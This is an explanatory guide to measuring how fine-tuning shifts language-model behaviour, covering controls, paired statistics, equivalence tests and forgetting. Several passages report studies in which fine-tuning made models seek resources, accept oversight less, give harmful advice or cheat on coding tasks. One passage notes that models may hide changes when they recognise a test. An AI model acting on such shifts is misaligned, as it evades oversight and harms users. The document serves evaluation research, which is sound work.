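# How to measure which behaviours change when a language model is fine-tuned for a new domain

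## What can change when a model is fine-tuned for a new domain?

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general-purpose chat model on contracts and legal questions, and a hospital might use clinical notes. This usually makes the model better at the chosen work, but it can also have unintended effects on other behaviour. The model may get worse at arithmetic, write shorter answers, or comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse.

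Evaluators measure such side effects by giving several models the same inputs and comparing the answers. The *original model* is the model before fine-tuning, usually one that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The *adapted model* is the same model after fine-tuning. A *shift* is a difference in behaviour between the adapted model and a stated reference on the same inputs. Many papers call a shift *drift*, or *forgetting* when it harms an ability or reliable behaviour of the original model.

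### Weights, activations and directions

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, to produce a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input.

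The activation at one layer for one token is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A researcher can average the activations over answers that refuse a request, do the same for answers that comply, and subtract one average from the other to get a *direction* associated with refusal. After fine-tuning, the researcher can measure how far the model's activations have moved along that direction. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence.

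### What each training method does

All the common fine-tuning methods make many small changes to the weights, each intended to lower a number called the loss. The methods differ in what the loss measures and where the answers used in training come from.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes an example answer y more probable given a prompt x. The loss is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), summed over the answer's tokens, so less probable tokens add more to it. The model learns from the length, tone and layout of the example answers as well as their facts. For example, training on terse legal answers teaches the model both law and a terse style.

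Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference. The loss is −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)). Here r⁺ is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the original probability of the better answer, and r⁻ is the same quantity for the worse one. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the balance between fitting the preferences and staying near the original model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that because the loss depends only on the gap between r⁺ and r⁻, the probability of both answers can fall, as long as the worse one falls further. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the training data, though Lambert adds that the practical effect is not well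 understood.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at a problem without being given example answers to imitate. An automatic check marks each attempt as right or wrong, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. According to Lambert, RLVR may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, while SFT typically makes one or two passes.

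RLVR tends to leave a model closer to where it started, because it can only reinforce answers that appear among the model's own attempts. SFT can pull the model towards answers far from anything it would have written. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. The paper also used a small image-classification task for which it was possible to work out the correct labels that departed least from the original model's outputs. Models trained by SFT on those labels forgot even less than models trained by reinforcement learning. These results suggest that forgetting depends on how far the training answers lie from what the model would already produce,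 and that the choice of method is only a rough guide to that distance.

LoRA can be used with any of these losses. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model computes with the sum, so a small addition can change its answers a great deal even though the original weights are untouched.

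### Why training on one task reaches others

The weights that help a language model parse a contract also help it parse a recipe, so fine-tuning that improves its performance on legal text may worsen its performance on other text.

One training step changes each weight j by −ηgⱼ, where η is the step size and gⱼ is the slope of the new task's loss with respect to that weight. If hⱼ is the slope of the loss on a task the model could already do, that older loss changes by roughly −ηΣgⱼhⱼ. Updating a weight therefore helps the old task when its two slopes have the same sign and damages it when they have opposite signs. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) sorted weights this way and found that 50–75% contributed to forgetting and 25–50% helped the old task, though generally too weakly to make up for the damage.

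In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) estimated which larger components of a model mattered most for sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They then fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on another of a different type. The more components the two tasks shared, the more performance on the second task fell. To test whether this sharing caused the loss, they froze the shared components during training, which recovered part of the lost performance. Sharing at this level therefore does not explain all of the loss, and the largest model they tested had only 7 billion parameters.

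The original model is also the product of several rounds of training, in which it learned to follow instructions, refuse some requests and converse in a certain manner. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that each new round risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

### Ability, default behaviour and execution

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, divide what may shift into three groups, labelled CAN, WILL and HOW.

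CAN covers what a model is able to do when prompted as well as possible. The adapted legal model has lost an ability if it can no longer convert a recipe from cups to grams, however carefully it is prompted. WILL covers what a model does by default. When asked how to remove a wine stain, the original model gave five steps and a warning about bleach. The adapted model gives one line, though it still produces the full version on request. HOW covers how reliably a model follows instructions. When told to answer every question in a conversation with a three-column table, the adapted model does so once and then returns to paragraphs.

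The distinction matters because an ordinary test score mixes these things together. A model that knows the answer but puts it in the wrong format gets the same zero as a model that does not know. Thede and colleagues therefore reuse some tests with different scoring: GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, serves to measure accuracy, willingness to answer harmless questions, and the ability to keep to a required format. (Their headline case is a legal fine-tune whose general-knowledge score barely moved while its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.)

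Gains need the same scrutiny as losses. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) traced about two-thirds of one Qwen model's accuracy gain under RLVR to the model learning to end its reply after submitting an answer. Someone who looked only at the score would have greatly overestimated how much mathematics the training taught.

### The three-way comparison

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original shows whether behaviour changed, but not why. The change could come from the new content, from the long series of weight updates, or both, since that many updates would have altered the model to some extent whatever the content.

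A *matched control* separates them. It is a second fine-tune of the same original model, with the same number of examples, the same training settings and, as far as possible, answers of the same length and form, but without the content suspected of causing the change. The original model and both fine-tunes then answer the same inputs. Some inputs should come from the target domain, some from other specialist domains and some from general use. For a legal model, these might be contract questions, then medical and tax questions, then emails and household arithmetic. Results for the three sets should be reported separately, because a change within the target domain is at least partly intended.

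*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies broad misalignment after narrow training and discards any test question in the same subject area as the training data. If a model trained on insecure code writes malware on request, it is only repeating what it learned in training, which is not evidence of broad misalignment.

In this hypothetical experiment, a developer fine-tunes one model on legal questions and a control model on the same number of general questions, then counts how often each advises seeing a doctor when a health question calls for it. Each row below gives invented numbers for one possible result.

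| Original model | Matched control | Adapted model | Likely source of the 20-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 70% | Almost all from fine-tuning as such |
| 90% | 89% | 70% | Almost all from the legal content |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | Half from each |
| 90% | 96% | 70% | The legal content, which also cancelled a gain |

The four rows differ only in the second column, but they need different remedies. Changing the legal data would do little in the first case and might solve the problem in the second.

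Real results show the same variety, even within one experiment. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. The control was trained on the same questions with correct answers. The original model refused 87% of a set of harmful requests, the control 79% and the adapted model 62%. Comparing only the original and adapted models would attribute the whole 25-point drop to the harmful advice, but the control's refusal rate also fell, by about a third as much. On a different measure, how often the model declines resources and access beyond what its task needs, the figures were 96%, 97% and 85%, so only the adapted model's rate fell. The refusal test had only 35 requests, too few to distinguish the control's drop from noise. With the model's step-by-step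 reasoning switched off, however, the control's refusal rate was 31 points lower than the original's.

Measurements of the model's internals need a control at least as much. In the same experiments, Kaplan found that fine-tuning on correct medical advice, the control, moved the model along a direction associated with power-seeking. This shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content, although the control model behaved no worse. Movement along a direction may therefore reflect something other than what its label describes.

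An evaluator also cannot measure the effect of fine-tuning once and subtract it from every later result, because the effect can vary between cases. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examined four cases in which a defence, meaning a change to a model intended to reduce one risk, had increased another. The controls were models fine-tuned on school arithmetic with a matched amount of updating. In two cases, the control lowered the risk that the defence had raised. In the other two, it raised that risk, but by much less than the defence did (10.1% against 35.7%, and 19.9% against 56.3%).

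The right match depends on the question. Kaplan and Domingues and colleagues keep the prompts and change the answers, which isolates the effect of the answers but does not measure the effect of the domain, because both models have trained on it. A developer who suspects that the domain itself caused a change needs something closer to the control in *CapTrack*, which uses general-purpose data equal in quantity to the legal mixture. Like any fine-tuning data, the control data has its own style and content, which will also affect the model.

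One way to test whether the size of the weight changes explains a change in behaviour is to make random changes of the same size without training. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) did this for a model whose safety measure on Korean prompts had worsened by 14.1 points after fine-tuning on harmless data. Of two sets of random changes, each as large as the real ones in every part of the model, one raised the measure by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3 points. Size alone therefore does not explain the worsening, at least in that training run. The test cannot show whether the content of the training data or training itself was responsible, so it can supplement a matched control but not replace one.

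### When a shift is not a loss

A change in behaviour may be an improvement. Elcock and colleagues compared four models before and after SFT on mathematics and programming, using 15 measures that ranged from truthfulness to the refusal of harmful requests. Of the 60 comparisons, 28 moved in the desirable direction and 30 in the undesirable one. When they added a penalty for departing from the original model, both kinds of change tended to shrink, because the penalty does not distinguish between them.

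The direction of a change often doesn't show whether it is an improvement. A lawyer searching a contract may want only the clause number, so an adapted model that answers in one line has improved. An equally short answer to a question about two medicines could leave out the warning that they interact. Counting the words per answer would show the same change in both cases. Whoever runs the comparison therefore has to decide which changes are welcome for each measure and each intended use, preferably before seeing the results.

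## When is a measured difference real, and when is a real one missed?

Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. The fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals, or the gap may vanish when the evaluator runs the same test again. A stricter standard of proof leads to fewer false alarms (reported changes that did not happen) but more misses (real changes that are overlooked), so an evaluator needs to know how often a test makes each error.

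### Where false alarms come from

A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, 20 times each across four temperatures. A second language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

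Testing at temperature zero can hide a shift in behaviour. If the original model refuses a request 95% of the time and the adapted model 60%, and a single token determines whether each model refuses, both will refuse every time at temperature zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores.

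The judge adds errors of its own. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one fixed set of answers with different judges and scoring rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. One rule they varied, whether a score exactly on the cut-off counts as misaligned, can matter a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), where the cut-off was 30, the judge used only ten different scores across 2,100 answers, and more than four fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30.

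Comparisons between models depend less on the choice of cut-off or judge than the rates themselves do. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs to about 509,000 scored answers. At every cut-off, more than 96% of the retrained models showed less misalignment than before. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 81% of one judge's scores were 0 or 10, compared with only 39% of another's, but the two judges ranked the answers in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.60).

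Scoring both models with the same judge cancels any constant offset in its scores. Kaplan argues that this cancels the judge's biases, but other biases remain. The judge in Kaplan's study recognised only 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice. Such a judge would measure a true gap of 40 points as about 31. Fine-tuning may also change a model's style, and a judge may then score answers of equal substance differently.

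Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose datasets, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, so the direction of the change was reliable, but its size varied between runs. Other behaviours vary far more. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, planted a persona in their training data. Under one test prompt, some of the resulting models never showed the persona, while others showed it in 90% of their answers.

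More test questions cannot reduce the variation between training runs. Whether that variation matters depends on the claim. A developer deploying one fine-tuned model needs to know how that model behaves, regardless of what other runs would have produced. The claim that legal data causes a shift is about all such runs, and one adapted model and one control are only weak evidence for it. Domingues and colleagues ran one fine-tune for each of 104 combinations of model and dataset, and they acknowledge that their intervals leave out the variation between runs.

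Evaluators can also overestimate how precise their results are by treating related questions as independent. If a model misreads a question, it will probably misread a paraphrase of it too, so six paraphrases provide less information than six separate questions. Miller gives the example of a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.86 percentage points. Allowing for the repetition raised it to 1.62. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same correction tripled the standard error.

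*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compared how often models answered Bangla exam questions mostly in English before and after fine-tuning, with nine outputs per question from each model. If fine-tuning had made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" would be interchangeable. The study therefore swapped the labels at random 200,000 times, switching all of a question's outputs together, to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

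Paraphrases are still useful because a single wording can mislead. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes how a model may fail the original question but answer a paraphrase correctly, or the reverse. Averaging over several wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it doesn't increase the number of independent questions.

### Pairing and the null test

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question, which removes much of the noise. Let A and B be the two models' scores on a question, and d̄ the average difference over n questions. Then

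Var(d̄) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)] / n

Var is the variance, and the variance of d̄ is the square of its standard error. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Ignoring the pairing leaves out the last term and so overstates the noise.

Suppose the test at the start of this section had 400 requests. Both models refused 340 of them, neither refused 36, only the original refused 20, and only the adapted model refused 4. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the refusal rate falls by 4 points with a standard error of 2.3. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, so chance could explain the fall. Pairing the results by request reduces the standard error to 1.2 and gives an interval from 1.6 to 6.4, which excludes zero and so is evidence of a real fall.

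*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise in the models' answers. When two models are compared question by question (pairing), the noise in the answers is usually larger, so averaging several answers per question reduces the total noise further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 12 points to reach statistical significance without pairing or averaging, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

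A *null test* checks whether the resulting error bars are wide enough. The evaluator samples one unchanged model twice and analyses the two sets of answers as though they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. A much larger share, such as 10 of 40, would mean the error bars are too narrow. Kaplan ran this test for 40 combinations of model and setting. On one set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero, as expected. Of the other two sets, one had a single interval that excluded zero and the other had none.

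Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formulas understate uncertainty on test sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model refuses all 35 requests in a test, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that refuses only 92% of the time would also refuse all 35 in about one test in 20.

A null test measures only the noise from sources that vary between its two samples. It misses variation between training runs if both samples come from one fine-tune, and variation between servers if both were run on one server. In Kaplan's study, the unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points from one server to another.

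### Many comparisons and three verdicts

An evaluator who checks 20 independent behaviours, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Holm correction reduces that chance to at most 5%. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. To count as significant, the smallest p-value must fall below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models (15 pairs) on 1,497 shared questions. Claims about which model was better in each pair held up only when the analysis both matched the models' answers question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

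Another safeguard is to explore with one set of questions and confirm the findings with a new set. Kaplan first tested seven kinds of behaviour, found clear changes in two, and retested those two with newly written questions. One of them had fallen by about 18 points in the first run and fell by 12 in the second. Some shrinkage is normal, because the largest of several noisy results are more likely to have been inflated by chance.

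The failure to find a significant difference does not establish that nothing changed. A test with very few questions will rarely find anything significant, however much the model has changed. An *equivalence test* addresses this with a margin, set beforehand, within which a shift would be too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points either way, it leads to three verdicts:

- **Shifted:** the 95% interval excludes zero, as with an interval from −14 to −6.
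- **Equivalent:** the 90% interval lies wholly inside the margin, as with −2 to +3. The narrower interval is correct here because the method makes two separate checks, one at each edge of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.
- **Indeterminate:** neither condition holds, as with −9 to +1. The model may not have changed at all, or it may have changed by more than the margin allows.

An interval from −4 to −1 meets the first two conditions, so the shift is real but, if the margin was well chosen, too small to matter. Many reports that a fine-tune "had no effect" would be indeterminate by this standard.

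### How small a shift can a test detect?

Kaplan's study combines these methods in one test. Each *stem* is a single question about how the model would behave, such as whether it would accept being shut down by its operator. Thirty stems measure self-interest, by checking whether the model declines resources and access it doesn't need, and another 30 measure whether it accepts human oversight. Another model wrote six paraphrases of each stem. A third set has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A judge sorts the answers into categories such as "seeks the extra resource", "declines it" and "hedges", and only declining counts as aligned.

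Each model answers every wording twice, and the analysis pairs its answers with the other model's answers to the same wording. To find the interval, the analysis draws 30 times at random from the 30 stems, with repeats allowed, keeping all the paraphrases of each stem together, and recomputes the average difference. It does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three, so that 180 answers gave about as much information as 60 independent ones.

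The *minimum detectable shift* is the smallest true shift that a test would detect with a stated probability, here 80%. It equals 2.8 standard errors. A result counts as significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the result would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. For the result to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

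Small shifts are harder to detect in less consistent models. With reasoning on, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, and a test with 30 stems could detect a shift as small as about 3 points. Qwen with reasoning off was aligned about 85% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 63%, and for these the smallest shift the same test could detect was about 6.5 to 11 points. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so that test could easily miss a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%.

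Greater precision is expensive, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of stems. If s is the standard deviation of the difference from one stem to another, the minimum detectable shift is 2.8 × s/√n. Take s = 15.65 points, which matches one of Kaplan's comparisons:

- 30 stems: 2.8 × 15.65/√30 = 8.0 points
- 120 stems: 2.8 × 15.65/√120 = 4.0 points

Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many stems, because that shift is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of stems. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point shift on the less consistent models would take 50 to 140 stems.

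A better judge would have helped little, since the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and asking each question more times can reduce it. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable shift from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because the differences between questions remain.

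Correcting for many comparisons makes real shifts harder to detect. With 20 behaviours, the strictest Holm threshold requires a result about 3.02 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. By the same arithmetic, the minimum detectable shift rises from 2.8 to almost 3.9 standard errors, so detecting a shift of the same size as before would take nearly twice as many questions. An evaluator can avoid much of this loss of sensitivity by naming a few behaviours of main interest in advance.

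Differences in rare behaviours are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. A widely used test for broad misalignment has eight questions. Asking each one 500 times would produce 4,000 answers, but they would cover only eight independent questions.

### A shift that reasoning hid

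A precise test can still miss a large change if it measures the model in the wrong condition. Kaplan showed this by repeating the medical fine-tuning, each time replacing a larger share of the control's correct answers with harmful ones. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no such reasoning phase.

The table gives the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points relative to the control under the same setting. It also gives the share of harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not in the training data.

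| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest: Llama | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning off | Harmful advice: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% | 26% |
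| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% | 40% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% | 53% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected by the harmful data until it made up almost the whole training set. Doses of 1%, 5% and 7.5% had no detectable effect either. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the dose rose. Acceptance of oversight also fell by 10 to 20 points at doses of 75% and above.

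At 75% harmful with reasoning on, the 90% interval for self-interest ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points. This supports equivalence within a 5-point margin for the model with reasoning on. But an operator who later switched reasoning off to save time or money would be running a model that had shifted by about 30 points. At 25% harmful with reasoning off, the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so the result is indeterminate.

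Kaplan also measured the models' activations along directions associated with seven traits, on each prompt before the model began reasoning. Qwen's activations had moved 20% of their full distance along the power-seeking direction at a 25% dose, 49% at 50%, 71% at 75% and 94% at 90%. At the 75% dose, Qwen's self-interest score with reasoning off had also moved 71% of the way. The match was looser for Llama, whose activations had moved 94% of the way at that dose while its behaviour had moved only 61%. Chance in training limits what these measurements can show, because two fine-tunes on the same data with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full movement on some traits.

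### How reasoning changed the result

A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the self-interest shift at the 75% dose. Kaplan cut off Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. The shift was −20.9 points with no reasoning and −4.7 after 256 tokens, usually before the model had finished reasoning. Longer reasoning made little further difference. At the 100% dose, 256 tokens removed only about half of the shift.

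To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Kaplan replaced it with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one repeated sentence. At the 75% dose, the shift was about −15 points with either filler, −22.9 with nothing before the answer and −4.7 with the model's own reasoning. The content therefore seems to matter, and having a reasoning phase at all may also reduce the shift. The evidence for the second effect is weak, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning had an interval that excluded zero.

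Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly.
- Reasoning may give the original safety training a chance to take effect again.
- Reasoning brings every model close to a perfect score, which leaves little room for differences to show.

Lack of room at the top of the scale cannot fully explain why the difference between the models was smaller with reasoning on. The odds of an aligned answer were about 5.3 times higher for the control than for the 75% fine-tune with reasoning off, but only about 1.4 times higher with reasoning on. Odds do not bunch up near the top of the scale as percentages do, so the difference really did shrink. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation directly, but Kaplan did not try it.

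Kaplan also checked whether the model reasoned in an openly self-interested way and then gave a well-behaved answer, and found little sign of this. At the 75% dose, the judge rated 95% of the reasoning and 95% of the answers as aligned, and only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. The check was rough because Kaplan had validated the judge only on answers.

The broad result is convincing because it appeared across several doses and in two kinds of behaviour, but the exact sizes are less certain. Kaplan measured the 75% fine-tune without reasoning in three separate experiments and found shifts of −30.4, −22.9 and −20.9 points, so "20 to 30 points" is a better summary than the first figure. Most doses had only one training run. With reasoning on, most of the fine-tunes ran on different servers from the control, which introduces up to about 3 points of uncertainty.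 The 5-point figure came from the planning stage, but Kaplan calculated the equivalence bounds after the experiments.

Kaplan discarded unfinished answers and asked again, which may also have hidden part of the shift, because the shift seemed larger in the longest reasoning. With reasoning on, even the control used up its 8,000 tokens at least once on 30% of the questions, while the original model almost never did. An evaluator should therefore report how often each model fails to finish, and treat a change in that rate as a finding in itself.

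The study tested two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, only in chat. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice also lowered the self-interest score, by 41 points on Llama but only 6 on Qwen with reasoning on. The Qwen drop was no longer distinguishable from zero after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning also hides shifts in larger models. Testing with reasoning both on and off is little extra work compared with the risk of missing a change this large.

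### Averages, tools and answer formats

Averaging over many behaviours can hide a change in one of them. In Kaplan's first run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour moved by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. Domingues and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they compared pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the eight-question misalignment test. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 (where 1 is the worst possible deterioration) on at least one of eight specific behaviours. Deception accounted for most of the largest gaps.

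A chat test may also be a poor measure of how a model behaves as an agent with access to tools such as a file system or a payment service. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and had become misaligned more widely. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat evaluations, but the misalignment persisted in agent tasks. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that models which followed safety rules in text-only tests broke them once they had tools.

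Agents do not always do worse than chat results suggest. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scored safety and helpfulness separately on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. Earlier work in chat had led the researchers to expect that training for helpfulness would badly damage safety, but their results suggest that the effects of safety training may persist. A developer who plans to deploy an agent therefore needs to test it on agent tasks, whether its chat results are good or bad.

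The format of the answer can matter as much. Kaplan reports that Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate. By the calculation above, detecting a doubling from 0.68% takes about 3,400 independent answers in each format.

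Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger effect when the requested format resembled the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When they asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the mixture. A question's subject can also trigger misaligned answers. A model trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

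Some test questions outside the training domain should therefore use the format of the training data. For a model fine-tuned for legal work, an evaluator might ask a household question and request the answer as numbered clauses.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and statistical methods can't correct for that. Two judges gave Kaplan's questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like test questions. The shift was no larger or smaller on the more test-like questions, which is mildly reassuring about accidental changes in behaviour but does little to rule out a model concealing a change on purpose. Questions drawn from real use are harder to recognise as tests, and measuring the model's activations provides a check that doesn't rely on its answers.

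## What has the adapted model forgotten?

Neural networks can lose old skills when they are trained on new tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. In the classical version, according to Hou and colleagues, a network learns a series of tasks one after another, with little or no access to the data from earlier ones.

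In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier task:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ* is the value of weight j after the earlier task, Fⱼ estimates how much that task depends on weight j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs a known set of earlier tasks to protect. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such set, because the range of its existing abilities is vast and perhaps unbounded.

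Evaluators therefore choose a sample of old tasks and average the damage. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the measure as

drop = (1/M) Σ [A₀(j) − A₁(j)]

where A₀(j) and A₁(j) are the accuracy on old task j before and after fine-tuning, and M is the number of old tasks. In one of their runs, SFT on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score there by 11.1 points. Its average on the other tasks fell by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning on the same questions gained 14.6 points with no drop elsewhere.

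The "other tasks" in that average were instruction following, arithmetic puzzles, competition mathematics and two safety tests. A developer can tell from a fall of 38.5 points that something went badly wrong, but not which of these scores fell or why.

### Counting losses and gains

An average score can also stay the same while the answers to individual questions change. If a model forgets one US president and learns another, its score is unchanged, but a user who asks about the first president gets a wrong answer. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) therefore tracks each question separately. It defines forgetting (F) as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and backward transfer (BT) as the share that went from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by BT − F, so equal losses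 and gains cancel out.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only luck. To correct for that, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Guesses then fail (k − 1)/k of the time, so a model with accuracy a has made lucky guesses on a share x = (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. The corrected measure of forgetting is

F_true = F − x_before × (1 − a_after), or zero if this is negative.

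For gains, the amount to subtract is (1 − a_before) × x_after.

A model might answer 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning. An ordinary report would show no change, even if 90 answers had gone from right to wrong and another 90 from wrong to right.

- **Lucky guesses before training:** 300 wrong answers imply 300/3 = 100 lucky ones, so the model really knew 600 answers.
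- **Losses put down to guessing:** 100 × 0.3 = 30.
- **Corrected losses:** 90 − 30 = 60, which is 10% of what the model knew.

The gains work out the same way, at 60.

This correction may be too small. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, and the model still doesn't know the same 400 answers. If it guesses again on the 100 of those questions it had guessed correctly, it will get 75 wrong by chance alone. The formula allows for only 30 such losses because it uses the model's error rate across all questions, which is 30%, instead of its error rate when guessing, which is 75%. In that case, only 15 of the 90 losses would need another explanation.

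However, real models don't guess evenly. A model with a fixed misconception picks the same wrong option every time, so it changes its answer less often than the formula assumes. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model could occasionally get a question wrong even when it knew the answer. The null test from the previous section avoids these assumptions. If the unchanged original model loses 70 answers between two runs, the 90 should be compared with that 70.

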